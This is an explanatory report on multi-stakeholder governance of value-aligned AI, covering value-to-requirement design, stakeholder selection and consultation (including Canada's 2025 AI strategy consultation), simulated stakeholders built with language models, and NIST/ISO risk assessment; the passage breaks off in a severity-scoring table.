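# Multi-stakeholder approaches to value-aligned AI: governance, risk assessment and disagreement

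## Values, requirements and the purpose of consultation

Value alignment means making an AI system's behaviour accord with human values such as privacy, fairness or autonomy. This definition leaves open whose values count and who decides. Many public bodies and expert groups recommend settling these questions by consulting stakeholders, assessing risks, setting rules and checking compliance. A stakeholder is any person or organisation that has a right, share, claim or interest in the system, or is affected by it. In a multi-stakeholder process, companies, governments, civil society, experts and affected people all contribute to a decision. Governance is the broader term for the laws, standards, contracts and internal policies that people use to direct and check how others build and use AI.

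*AI Value Alignment* (2024), a white paper by the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on the Future of AI, gives a compact version of the recommendation. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, co-chaired the council, whose other members were academics, company executives, foundation staff and one government official. The paper draws on a tradition of designing technology around moral values, dating to the 1980s, and combines all three activities in one procedure.

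### Two questions inside alignment

Alignment raises the technical question of how to make a system reliably follow a given set of values. It also raises the normative questions of which values the system should follow and who has the right to choose them.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, which concerns the goals of a system's operator, from social alignment, which concerns everyone the system affects. They illustrate the failure of each with an invented case. In the first, a developer wants a program to screen job applications without racial bias and removes race from the training data, but the program infers race from names, addresses and schools and makes biased hiring decisions. This is a failure of direct alignment. In the second, a developer builds a recommendation system to maximise engagement on a social network. The system succeeds,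 but political polarisation rises sharply and the developer carries on. This is a failure of social alignment. Better engineering can fix the hiring program, but Korinek and Balwit turn to governance for the social network because the developer's goals conflict with other people's.

Even with a single user, "values" can mean several things. Korinek and Balwit list instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as possible targets. Suppose a patient tells a health assistant to cancel every reminder about a blood-pressure drug. The instruction is clear, but the patient may only intend to stop the phone buzzing at work. The patient skips half the doses, which reveals a preference for going without the drug, though better information about strokes might reverse that preference. The patient's interest probably lies in taking the drug. What the assistant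 ought to do, all things considered, depends on how much weight autonomy deserves against health, and neither measurement nor training on human behaviour can settle that. Someone still has to choose whose behaviour the assistant learns from, and some of people's choices reflect addiction, malice or being used to having little.

The technical part of alignment also constrains the normative part. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. This suits moral views on which the best action is the one with the greatest total benefit. Rights fit less easily, because a right rules out certain actions regardless of the total benefit. A team that chooses its training method before consulting people may therefore narrow the range of values they can choose from.

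People hold different and reasonable beliefs about value, so building any one moral theory into a widely used system would impose it on those who reject it, even if the theory were true. In one influential approach, philosophers therefore look for fair ways to choose principles without trying to settle which principles are true.

### From a value to a test

Turning a value like "privacy" into software takes a good deal of interpretation. *Design for values* (van de Poel, 2024) describes a values hierarchy with three levels. Values are at the top, norms are in the middle, and requirements are at the bottom. Norms are rules for what a value demands in a given setting, and requirements are testable properties of the system that are meant to satisfy a norm. *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (Delft Design for Values Institute, 2018) gives an example from one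 of van de Poel's lectures. For a hen-house, animal welfare is the value, enough living space is a norm under it, and the requirements include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen. Designers can also work upwards by asking what an existing requirement is for, which can reveal values that nobody had written down.

Designers cannot simply deduce norms from values or design requirements from norms. In *Designing for Human Rights in AI*, Aizenberg and van den Hoven (2020) break privacy down into informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure, then translate consent into an opt-in and confidentiality into a form of encryption. They point out that the same three norms could be insufficient or irrelevant in another setting. In *Governance by Glass-Box*, Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2019) express the move from value to norm as "X counts as Y in context C", which requires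 designers to record the context.

People also have to choose what a value means before they write norms for it. Van de Poel gives the example of a health app, whose design would differ under three conceptions of privacy. If privacy is secrecy, the app should collect as little personal data as possible and delete it after some time. If privacy is control, the app needs an interface where users decide who sees what, and a database that records their decisions. If privacy means that information should flow only where people find it appropriate, such as to the doctor but not to the employer, designers first have to establish those expectations and then build them in.

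The last step is to test the system against the requirements. Aler Tubella and colleagues propose monitoring only its inputs and outputs, so that a checker needs no access to its internal workings. In their example, a bank uses AI to advise on mortgages. Its stakeholders might agree that, from the customer's point of view, revealing only the personal information that the tax agency already has counts as respecting privacy. The requirement is then that no other type of data enters the system, which a monitor on the input can verify. Fairness is harder to check, because the monitor needs data about many applicants over a period and a region to establish that similar applicants receive similar treatment. The method is also only approximate, because a checker observes whether the system meets the requirements and infers from this that it respects the value.

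The World Economic Forum council runs patient autonomy through all four steps, for a hospital system that supports diagnosis and recommends treatment.

The council starts with the value of patient autonomy and notes that its meaning varies between cultures. In some, it means giving individual patients all the available information and letting them decide, while in others relatives commonly take part in the decision.

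The norm is that the system should respect patients' choices in treatment plans. If someone prefers a less aggressive treatment because of personal beliefs, the system should explain the relevant risks and benefits without coercion. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a design guide from a European project on farming technology, prohibits steering users towards one option, a rule that suits healthcare too.

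At the level of requirements, the council asks for decision-support tools that accept input from patients, give them tailored information and accommodate preferences such as family involvement. This is loose enough that two testers could disagree on whether a given screen complies. The IoF2020 guide is more specific, calling for tools to always reveal the options, inform users about the rival ones, and show the pros and cons of each. A hospital might require every recommendation to appear beside the medically accepted alternatives, with the risks of each, and patients to be able to record which relatives may take part.

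The council proposes to survey patient satisfaction and to measure how well the system supports culturally specific ways of deciding. Satisfaction is weak evidence of autonomy, since a patient whom the software has nudged towards the default may still be satisfied. A more direct test would sample cases in which patients had recorded a preference and count how often the system displayed the matching option before the doctor settled the plan.

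Working through the example in this way reveals conflicts that the word "autonomy" had hidden. The council gives the doctor the final decision, which may conflict with respect for the patient's choice. Involving relatives conflicts with another of the council's norms, that only authorised staff may see health data. In *AI value alignment*, a summary of the white paper, Larsen and Dignum find a similar tension between privacy and transparency in the same hospital, and suggest combining transparent algorithms with encryption. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the records, but someone must still decide whether relatives, such as a patient's daughter, should have access.

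The chain has two limits. First, Van de Poel concedes that there are currently no good methods for validating whether a design embeds the intended values, and that few projects have carried several values through a whole design and then evaluated the result. Second, when the discussion at the Delft lecture turned to whether someone who cares about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all, Van de Poel agreed that the question was important but said that the approach does not cover it. A hospital could likewise meet every autonomy requirement on its list without anyone having asked patients whether they want the system.

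### The recommended cycle

The World Economic Forum council places this chain inside a repeating six-step procedure that runs from the first idea for a system to its daily use. In this procedure, an audit is a documented check of a system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated standards. Outsiders or an internal team may carry it out. A red line is a limit on AI behaviour or use that nobody may cross, whatever the benefits.

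| Step | What people do | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Identify values | Stakeholders name the values at stake; the project team interprets them as norms | Values and norms for this setting |
| Assess risks | The team looks for ethical and societal harms | Harms to prevent, and proposed red lines |
| Design | Engineers turn norms into requirements, build prototypes and try them out with users | A system, its performance measures, and a record of the values considered and the tests done |
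| Audit | Independent reviewers and internal teams compare the system with the standards | Findings and faults to correct |
| Monitor | Operators track the system in use and collect feedback | Evidence of drift, complaints and breaches |
| Revise | The team and stakeholders update norms, requirements and red lines | A new starting point for the first step |

Each step builds on the one before, so an early omission affects all the later steps. Suppose that the hospital's first round of talks identifies autonomy as a value, but nobody mentions families. The risk assessors, whose work also involves value judgements, will then have little reason to consider whether relatives might read records against a patient's wishes. The engineers will not build a permission setting, and the auditors, who compare the system with its stated requirements, will find nothing wrong. The gap will emerge only during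 monitoring, probably through a complaint. The council therefore stresses that developers should document which values they considered, which tests and techniques they used, and which uses they regard as appropriate. An outsider can then at least see that families are missing from the list.

Revision also matters when nobody has made a mistake. Van de Poel mentions Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera. People felt that it intruded on their privacy even when it was not recording, so designers who had thought of privacy as control over information had to consider physical space as well. Consultation before launch might not have revealed this.

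### Three purposes of consultation

Consultation means asking people for their views while someone else makes the decision. It occurs at almost every step of the cycle, and people recommend it for at least three purposes.

The most modest purpose of consultation is to gather information. Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe research on robots that lift patients out of hospital beds. An engineer sees the task as lifting the patient at the right angle and speed and lowering them safely into a wheelchair. For the patient, being lifted is also part of a relationship with the carer, which affects whether the patient is honest about symptoms and takes the prescribed medicine. Designers could learn this from a handful of good interviews. This kind of consultation succeeds if the decision-maker learns something relevant, and it does not need a representative sample or anyone's consent to the outcome.

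Legitimacy requires more than a good design, because it must give people reason to accept a decision even when they would have chosen otherwise. Ten interviews may lead to an excellent design and still give the hospital's other patients no reason to accept it. Those patients will want to know who had the chance to speak and for how long, whether the questions allowed for unwelcome answers, and whether the people in charge replied to objections.

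Sharing power means giving participants a decision right, the formal power to make, share or block a decision. Participants can have many degrees of influence without one. A simple check is whether they could have changed the outcome against the organiser's wishes, and if they could, the process is, strictly speaking, no longer consultation.

The white paper does not separate three purposes of stakeholder participation. Stakeholders should take part so that everyone properly understands how the designers have interpreted the values, so that trust grows, and so that users, including members of marginalised communities, have the power to influence development. When all three are called "engagement", an organiser can easily collect information and claim legitimacy.

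Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the ministry running the consultation on Canada's national AI strategy, gathered answers to 26 questions online from 1 to 31 October 2025. More than 11,300 participants submitted about 64,600 responses. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) reports that the ministry used language models from four companies to read the responses and identify common themes. A task force of 28 people contributed another 32 reports. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy* lists themes in eight areas, including the supply of computing power, job losses, environmental impact and a wish for clear regulation.

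The Government of Canada's *Mobilisation au sujet de la prochaine stratégie du Canada en matière d'IA* (2026), the French edition of the official summary, describes the consultation as evidence of the country's commitment to democratic participation. Over 160 organisations and experts, by the count in ICLMG's *Civil Society Launches People's Consultation on AI*, had already rejected the consultation in an open letter in October 2025, which the British Columbia Civil Liberties Association published as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject "National Sprint" on AI Strategy*. They objected to the thirty-day limit, to survey questions that they thought favoured business, and to a task force without human rights or civil liberties representatives. They asked for an extension to 2 February 2026, a different task force and a rewritten survey. They also declined to take part and announced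 their own consultation. The ministry did not extend the public deadline, and Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, observes that short deadlines favour those with time and resources.

The signatories' refusal does not show what other Canadians thought of the process. But legitimacy matters most among people who expect to lose, and a large group of them had rejected the process before it produced anything.

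The ministry undertook to consider the feedback and then launch a strategy, but it did not offer to share power. Prime Minister Mark Carney announced the strategy on 4 June 2026. ISED's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) credits "extensive consultations" with guiding it. Global News' *5 things missing from Canada's AI strategy, from timelines to job impacts* says the strategy lacks any detailed mention of regulation, which was one of the themes the ministry had reported. The strategy does promise new privacy and online safety laws, so the responses may have had some effect, although no participant had a right to insist on one.

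The public would still have been divided if the process had been slower and fairer. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, a keyword analysis of the responses by journalists, found that people were about as concerned about harms as they were excited about economic benefits. The World Economic Forum council asks stakeholders to "reach consensus on red lines" and treats societal agreement as necessary for validating alignment at all, for example when deciding how much bias a certified system may show. Whether red lines need everyone's agreement is open to dispute, and the council names no procedure for cases where stakeholders disagree.

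That case is likely to be common, because people can disagree at every level of the chain. Van de Poel distinguishes disagreements about whether a value is relevant, how much it weighs against others, how best to conceive it, and what it requires in a particular design. Negotiation may produce a compromise, but van de Poel warns that the most powerful stakeholders can accept a morally unacceptable design. On the hospital's panel, some patients will want their families in the room and others will want them kept out of the records, but the engineers can ship the software with only one default setting. If the panel cannot agree, who chooses, by what rule, and why should the patients who lose accept the result?

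## Who counts as a stakeholder and how much say they get

The hospital's panel could disagree about relatives only because someone had included both kinds of patient. Organisers often choose a panel's members and set its powers before the participants arrive.

### Three tests of who counts

*Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) quotes the definition of a stakeholder from ISO 15288, an international engineering standard. Under this definition, a stakeholder is anyone with a "right, share, claim or interest" in a system, or in its having characteristics that meet their needs and expectations. This includes shareholders, regulators, rival firms and rejected loan applicants, and the definition doesn't rank them. The phrase about needs and expectations also suits customers better than people who would prefer the system not to exist.

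Under the all-affected principle in democratic theory, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) draws on the political theorists Robert Dahl and Jürgen Habermas for this principle and applies it to systems that influence loans, university admissions and the political content people see. The principle is partly circular, because who is affected depends on what the organiser decides. If a bank drops its plan for automated scoring, the people the system would have refused are never affected, yet they had the most reason to speak. A workable version has to include everyone whom any of the options might affect, which soon becomes a very large group. It also leaves open whether someone the system could bankrupt should have more say than someone it could only annoy.

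In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) proposed that managers' attention to a stakeholder depends on three attributes: power over the company, legitimacy and urgency. Legitimacy here means that people regard the stakeholder's relationship with the company as proper, which is different from the legitimacy of a decision. They predict that managers give low priority to a stakeholder with one attribute, moderate priority to one with two, and high priority to one with all three. This is plausible as a prediction about managers, but using it to decide whom to invite would favor stakeholders who already have the power to cause trouble and discount claims just because they aren't urgent.

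### Four hard cases

The tests give different answers when the people concerned are neither customers nor members of an organised group. Suppose a company sells banks a program that scores loan applicants.

| Who | Having an interest | Being affected | Power, legitimacy, urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants, who never use the program themselves | Yes: a claim to fair treatment, and often legal rights over their data | Yes, directly | Proper and often urgent claims, but little power |
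| Borrowers abroad, where a foreign bank has bought the program | Yes, though they may be unable to enforce their rights against the company | Yes, since borders make no difference | Little power, and managers may doubt that they owe them anything |
| Future people, such as children born in districts where the program has cut lending | Doubtful, since nobody yet exists to hold the claim | Yes, but the decision may influence who is born | No power and no means of pressing a claim |
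| Thousands of people with short credit histories who do not know one another | Yes, though each may have only a small stake | Yes, in large numbers | Power only if they organise |

The applicants are the easiest case, since they pass all three tests. The main danger is that the company treats the bank as its only user and overlooks them. Borrowers abroad pass the test of being affected as easily as domestic ones, but a national ministry answers to its own voters and has little incentive to listen to foreign borrowers.

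Future people need someone to speak for them, but nobody can ask them whether that person is right. People without an organisation have a milder version of this problem. A consumer association can represent them, but it has its own members and funders, who may have longer credit histories than the people it speaks for. The law can exclude people too. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023), a researcher on a social welfare project said that children were stakeholders but had no agency in the project because they could not legally make decisions.

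Being affected is the best of the three tests for drawing up a list of stakeholders, because it does not depend on anyone's ability to press a claim. Mitchell and colleagues' attributes are more useful afterwards, for predicting which stakeholders the organiser will drop.

### Choosing the participants

Since a list of everyone affected may run to millions, organisers have to choose among them, and each common method has its own bias.

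An open call costs little and formally excludes nobody, but the participants select themselves. Canada's online consultation worked this way, and its short deadline favoured people with time to spare. A large response cannot correct this bias, because more answers from the same kinds of people only make the skewed result look more reliable.

Inviting participants can bring in people who would never answer an open call, but only if the organiser thinks of them. Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI projects and interviewed 12 of their authors. In 74 of the 80 projects, the project leads chose the participants, often by guessing at people's backgrounds. One interviewee described the method as "just talk to some of your friends". Another admitted that the team had started with people who were easy to contact and left out the groups the system was supposed to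 benefit. Researchers in only six projects built relationships with community groups and let them help pick the participants.

A quota sample fixes in advance how many people from each group will take part. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2026) recruited 109 US residents for *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The sample was split evenly between women and men, and between white people and people of colour. Quotas balance only the traits that the organiser counts, so the sample still included only people who do paid surveys online.

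A lottery draws names at random from a list such as a population register. Supporters of deliberation, in which participants exchange reasons before judging, often use one to assemble a small group with a wide range of views. The organiser no longer chooses who takes part, although bias returns when some of those drawn decline. A lottery can also miss small minorities. If a group makes up 2% of the population, a random panel of 40 will include none of its members about 45% of the time (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). Organisers can prevent this by reserving seats, but only for groups they have thought of. A lottery also can't select future people, because no register lists them.

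The best way to choose participants depends on the purpose of the consultation. A developer who needs to know how a scoring program fails people with short credit histories should recruit those people. A government that wants the public to accept a decision has more reason to use a lottery, because people who dislike the decision will find it harder to claim that the panel was chosen to favor one side.

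### Arnstein's ladder

Stakeholders gain little from a seat on a panel that has no power to decide anything. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight types of participation by how much power citizens have over the end product. Arnstein was writing about American town planning during urban renewal and the civil rights movement, and defined participation as a redistribution of power to "have-not citizens".

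The two lowest rungs, manipulation and therapy, are non-participation. Officials use meetings to "educate" or "cure" the people who attend. Arnstein called the next three rungs tokenism. The first is informing, where officials tell citizens about a plan but give them no way to reply. The next is consultation, where officials collect opinions through surveys, neighbourhood meetings and hearings. Arnstein accepted that consultation could be a legitimate step, but called it a "sham" on its own because citizens have no assurance that anyone will consider their ideas. The fifth rung is placation. The Citizen's Handbook, a guide for community groups, gives the example of hand-picked "worthies" on committees, who can advise indefinitely while others make the decisions.

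Citizens gain decision rights only on the top three rungs. In a partnership, they negotiate with officials and share decisions. Under delegated power, they have the dominant say over a particular plan or programme, and under citizen control they run it. By this measure, the online survey for Canada's AI strategy was consultation, and the task force was closest to placation.

Officials who grant a decision right can often withdraw it. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) therefore emphasises power that participants hold independently of the institution. Its example is UTOPIA, a Scandinavian project in which workers helped design their own technology. Trade unions backed the project's legal agreement, so the workers' influence did not depend on the employer's goodwill. The paper argues that this idea largely disappeared when designers of computer systems adopted the ladder of participation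 as a scoring guide. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places many "participatory" AI initiatives in the ladder's tokenistic middle, and recommends rights to audit a system, contest its use and trigger a pause.

A higher rung on the ladder is not always better. Mushkani and colleagues point out that in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice, technical oversight and legal accountability may limit what participants can decide. The ladder also measures how much power citizens have, but not which citizens have it. A residents' committee with full control over a neighbourhood camera system could point the cameras at passers-by from the next district, who have no seat on the committee.

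### What participants could decide

Delgado and colleagues looked for decision rights in their 80 projects and found few. Participants helped to shape the user interface in all 80. In eight projects, the researchers involved them to shape the system's scope and purpose. In a possibly overlapping group of eight, participants could influence the model itself, for example its input features or the threshold at which it flags a case. None of the projects let them rule out AI as a solution. This is partly a selection effect, since a project that had dropped AI would be unlikely to appear in a collection of AI projects. Even so, participants joined after someone else had made the biggest decision, which was whether to use AI.

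Most of the contact was also brief. Of the 68 projects that gathered preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, 57 did so only once. Three of the 80 projects kept community members involved from beginning to end. The researchers blamed short funding periods, the academic calendar and management's performance targets. One defended a two-hour session as better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues say this isn't always true, because a token exercise can use up people's time and take the place of a more serious one.

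In *Voices in the Loop*, Mushkani (2026) mapped 131 projects that had a documented way for participants to influence decisions, excluding ordinary user testing. Mushkani classed 39 as community-led, 26 as co-design and only six as public consultation. Participants helped to formulate the problem in 85 of the 131. Because of the selection criteria, these more encouraging results don't show that practice has improved since the earlier review. Mushkani searched mainly in English and German, which may help to explain why half of the records come from North America and Europe, and marked 24 projects as borderline entries in need of further review.

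In both collections, participants rarely helped develop or train the models. They had a role in model development in nine of Mushkani's projects and in model training in 16, which is close to the one in ten that Delgado and colleagues found. This gap is significant because training choices also limit which values a system can follow.

### Involvement in commercial practice

Both reviews cover self-described participatory projects. Kallina and colleagues wanted to know what ordinary commercial developers do and whether it matches public guidance.

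They first read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UNESCO, the OECD and Amnesty International, and left out guidance by companies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving stakeholders to shift decision power towards affected communities, and 26 to understand a system's social setting. Twenty-two recommended it to anticipate risks better, 16 to improve public understanding and trust, and 15 to enable public scrutiny.

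They then surveyed 130 AI practitioners, who answered most questions about one system they had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. The practitioners' reasons for involving people were mostly commercial: 58% wanted to understand stakeholders' needs, 48% wanted to improve usability and 41% wanted a better fit with customers' expectations. Only 11% wanted to give agency to the people the system affected, although this was one of the two most common reasons in the guidance.

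The choice of participants followed the same pattern. Typical end users took part in 58% of cases and outside domain experts in 23%. While 28% of practitioners said their system affected the general public, 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said it affected non-users, such as the loan applicants above, and 11% had involved them. This is roughly what Mitchell and colleagues' theory would predict, since customers can refuse to buy and the other groups cannot.

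Kallina and colleagues also tested whether teams were more likely to involve a group when they expected to affect it, and found no significant difference. For the public, their percentages correspond to involvement by three of the 37 practitioners who expected to affect it and two of the 93 who did not. With such small counts, the test could easily miss a real difference, so it does not show that expected impact is irrelevant to involvement. The finding that involvement was low is firmer, since 34 of the 37 practitioners who expected to affect the public did not involve it.

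Teams also tended to involve outsiders late. The most common methods, prototype testing (42%) and usability testing (41%), come after a team has fixed a system's purpose. None of the ten interviewees had worked out the purpose with users or affected non-users. Nearly all said that managers or client companies had set it, and three had used outside views to check whether the purpose was worth pursuing.

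Eight of the ten said what they learned from stakeholders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. Seven reported possible conflicts with the personal beliefs of managers or colleagues, who had careers and reputations invested in a plan. One interviewee had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group and found that management would act only if bad press threatened the company's figures. The same person described pressure to "try and get the answers that we want", under which even a well-chosen panel would have little effect.

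The sample limits how far these findings generalise. Kallina and colleagues recruited 99 of the 130 respondents through Prolific and the rest through their own online networks. Of the respondents, 82% were men, 84% lived in Europe and 78% had at most three years' experience with AI systems. The invitation mentioned stakeholder involvement, so it probably attracted people who care about it, and Kallina and colleagues reasonably suspect that practice elsewhere is worse. The survey may also understate involvement, because junior staff do not always know whom other departments have consulted. The ten interviewees volunteered, so "eight of ten" shows that such conflicts occur but is a poor estimate of how often. *Going public* (2023), an earlier study of commercial AI labs, offers some support for the findings. According to Kallina and colleagues, its participants knew the recommended methods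 but rarely saw their employers use them.

### Simulated stakeholders

Involving people takes time and money, so some teams use stand-ins. Delgado and colleagues found teachers playing children, actors playing patients, and statistical models trained on people's preferences that voted on their behalf. A researcher who built such models compared the work to hitting a moving target, because participants' priorities changed as they answered. Language models make stand-ins far cheaper, since a developer can prompt a model to answer as a surgeon, a patient or anyone else.

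Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Sees the Risk?*, used this approach to look for disagreements about risk. They studied a medical assistant that determines whether someone needs surgery, a self-driving vehicle and a fraud detector that blocks transactions. For each system, they asked GPT-4o to list nine kinds of stakeholder, with three each of users, people directly affected and people indirectly affected. They put each stakeholder into a short description, such as surgeons using the medical assistant, and reworded it in six ways. A second tool, also built on language models, then picked the relevant risks from a standard catalogue. They counted a risk for a stakeholder only if it appeared for every wording that produced any risks.

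Yadav and colleagues recorded a conflict whenever at least one stakeholder had a risk and at least one other did not. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for fraud detection (67%), 14 of 25 for the vehicle (56%) and 10 of 47 for the medical assistant (21%). The fraud case has only eight stakeholders because they discarded the ninth, which produced no risks. The method also generates a reason for each verdict, which can show that one stakeholder regards human review as a sufficient safeguard and another does not.

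These rates are little evidence of how much real surgeons and patients disagree. Yadav and colleagues didn't ask any, and they acknowledge that invented stakeholders may miss the complexity of real situations. Their definition of disagreement is also sensitive, since a split of eight against one counts the same as an even split.

The rule about wordings can make stakeholders appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose nine simulated stakeholders have identical views, and each wording independently brings up a certain risk 99% of the time. They will all end up with that risk only if it appears in all 54 answers, which has a probability of 0.99 to the power of 54, or about 58%. In nearly all the remaining 42% of cases, the method would report a conflict. The rule can also produce false agreement, because a risk that appears only occasionally will probably be on nobody's list, and the method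 counts nine verdicts of "not a risk" as consensus. This could be one reason why the medical assistant has both the longest list of risks and the lowest conflict rate.

Barnett and colleagues keep real people in the process. Members of the public had proposed measures against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. For political manipulation alone there were 31 measures, and so more than two billion possible combinations. A language model rewrote short stories about each harm as if a given combination were in force, and another model rated how severe and widespread the harm then seemed. A search program looked for combinations with a high score on

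F = αM − βC + γD

where M is the fall in perceived harm, C is the cost as estimated by the research team, and D is the support that members of the public had given to the measures. The weights α, β and γ express how much each consideration matters. With equal weights, the search selected one or two measures. When only harm counted, it selected 11 on average, including some that the team considered unlawful or technically impossible.

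To check the rating model, Barnett and colleagues compared its ratings with those of their 109 participants. The correlation was 0.79 for severity, 0.71 for the number of people affected and 0.62 for plausibility. In an earlier set of ratings, however, people had agreed very little with one another, with an average reliability score of 0.07, where 1 would be complete agreement. A model can match the average opinion of such a group without capturing the disagreement within it. Barnett and colleagues also found no consistent differences between demographic groups, which suggests that most of the variation was between individuals. Giving a model a demographic label would not reproduce that variation. They reject simulated public opinion as a substitute for human data.

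*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, who compared 3,200 people from 16 identity groups with models prompted to adopt those identities. They concluded that the models misportray the groups and flatten the differences within them. More detailed prompts may not solve this, since *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports that richer descriptions of a person fail to make a model match that individual. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) cites a study in which different models given the same instructions produced significantly different patterns of answers. A simulated dispute between a patient and a surgeon may therefore reflect the model more than either person.

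Simulation is more useful for preparing a consultation. *Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that policymakers could use simulated viewpoints to anticipate objections and identify people a proposal would affect differently. The loan company might learn that it had forgotten guarantors, who must pay if a borrower cannot, and invite some of them. A simulated guarantor has no finances of its own to describe, cannot refuse to take part, and gives real guarantors no reason to accept the result.

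## What a risk assessment measures and where values enter it

Much of the discussion among stakeholders concerns risks. A risk is a possible harm, described by its probability and severity. A risk assessment is a procedure for finding such harms, estimating both quantities and deciding which harms need action. It often produces a ranked list with a number beside each item. Producing these numbers takes several judgements about which harms matter and to whom, although the numbers look like measurements.

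### Two widely used guides

*Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, provides guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for managing any type of risk in any kind of organisation. This second edition is still current, but ISO is preparing a third and has closed the comment period on a committee draft.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a counterpart for AI, the *AI Risk Management Framework*. Version 1.0 is dated 26 January 2023 and followed workshops and several rounds of public comment. Organisations use it voluntarily. Its four functions are "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (the setting and possible impacts), "measure" (testing and tracking) and "manage" (priorities and responses). NIST added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024 and published a concept note for another, on critical infrastructure,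 in April 2026. It is also revising the main text, but version 1.0 was still current in early December 2026.

The two guides define risk differently. ISO defines it as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", meaning the objectives of the organisation doing the assessment. Harm to an outsider is therefore a risk only if it affects those objectives, though ISO also asks organisations to take account of their obligations and stakeholders' views. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), the framework's chapter on basic concepts, combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences, and counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the planet.

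### Scope, hazards and probability

Suppose a welfare agency uses software to look for fraud in benefit claims. The software can err by suspending an honest claimant's payments or by missing a fraudulent claim.

The agency first sets the assessment's scope, meaning the decisions, places and periods it covers. A narrow scope would cover only the software's accuracy, while a wider one would include the letter that tells claimants about a suspension, the telephone line they ring and the weeks they wait for an appeal. Much of the harm from a wrongful suspension arises in those weeks, so the narrow scope would make the system look safer. The scope also determines whether the agency can still decide against the software. NIST wants organisations to make an initial decision on whether to proceed after mapping the impacts, and to consider workable alternatives without AI. An agency that signs the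 contract before beginning its assessment has largely given up the chance to refuse the software or choose an alternative.

Next, the assessors list the hazards, the things that could cause harm. A hazard that nobody lists gets no score, however severe the harm. These lists can be political. The White House's plan for AI policy, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk management framework. Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing, warns that organisations may have to supplement the framework if they still want to protect against the related risks.

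The change could also affect who draws up the lists. NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the current version, has a category that prioritizes diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages risks, and there NIST asks for a team with varied backgrounds and expertise to inform decisions. Supporters of the removal regard such references as ideology in a technical document, and opponents think that deleting them is ideological. Whether the references stay or go, someone has to decide which harms an official list should mention.

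Assessors then estimate probabilities. NIST suggests using evidence from the system's expected use, similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Both of the agency's errors will be hard to count. The agency learns of wrongful suspensions mainly when claimants appeal, so people who don't appeal are missing from the figures. Missed fraud stays hidden unless investigators check a random sample of the claims the software cleared. NIST also recommends a human baseline, because an error rate means little until the agency knows how often its caseworkers made the same mistake.

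Suppose the agency settles on a probability of 0.04 per case for wrongful suspension and 0.10 for missed fraud. In 10,000 cases, it would expect 400 wrongful suspensions and 1,000 missed frauds.

An error rate per case differs from an error rate among honest or fraudulent claimants. A software company might report the second kind, saying that its product flags 4% of honest claimants and misses 10% of fraudulent ones. If 2% of claims are fraudulent, 10,000 cases include 9,800 honest claims and 200 fraudulent ones, so the product would cause 392 wrongful suspensions and miss 20 frauds. An agency that read the 10% as a share of all cases would expect 1,000 missed frauds, fifty times the actual number.

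Even with a careful estimate, an agency still has to decide how cautious to be. If the evidence puts wrongful suspensions between 2% and 8%, planning for 2% instead of 8% saves money on safeguards that may prove unnecessary, but it protects claimants less if the true rate is higher. Statistics can supply the range, but the choice within it depends on whether the agency would rather risk overspending on safeguards or underprotecting claimants.

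### Severity and expected harm

To compare the two errors, the assessors also need a measure of severity. The standard formula is

expected harm = probability × severity

and the total for several harms is the sum of these products. The formula works well when all the harms come in one natural unit. If a machine has a 2% chance of causing a loss of $50,000, the expected loss is $1,000.

A wrongful suspension and a missed fraud have no common unit of harm. The suspension may mean unpaid rent, hunger or the humiliation of being treated as a suspect, while the fraud means lost public money. The assessors could convert both into money, but losing $600 does more damage to a household without savings than to a government.

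Conversion also favours harms that already appear in an organisation's accounts. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) announces a draft guide that would help organisations express technology risks, including those from AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms. Executives could then compare these with other business risks and allocate money among them. That is a reasonable aim for a company's board, but in the benefits agency's accounts a wrongful suspension would appear as compensation, extra work and bad press. If the claimant borrowed from relatives and never complained, the accounts would show almost no cost.

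Many assessors use a severity scale from 1 to 5. Suppose that agency officials rate wrongful suspension 2 and missed fraud 3, while claimants rate them 5 and 1. Both groups accept the same probabilities, and the panel averages its members' severity scores.

| Who scores severity | Wrongful suspension | Missed fraud | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials only | 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 | 0.10 × 3 = 0.30 | Missed fraud |
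| Claimants only | 0.04 × 5 = 0.20 | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | Wrongful suspension |
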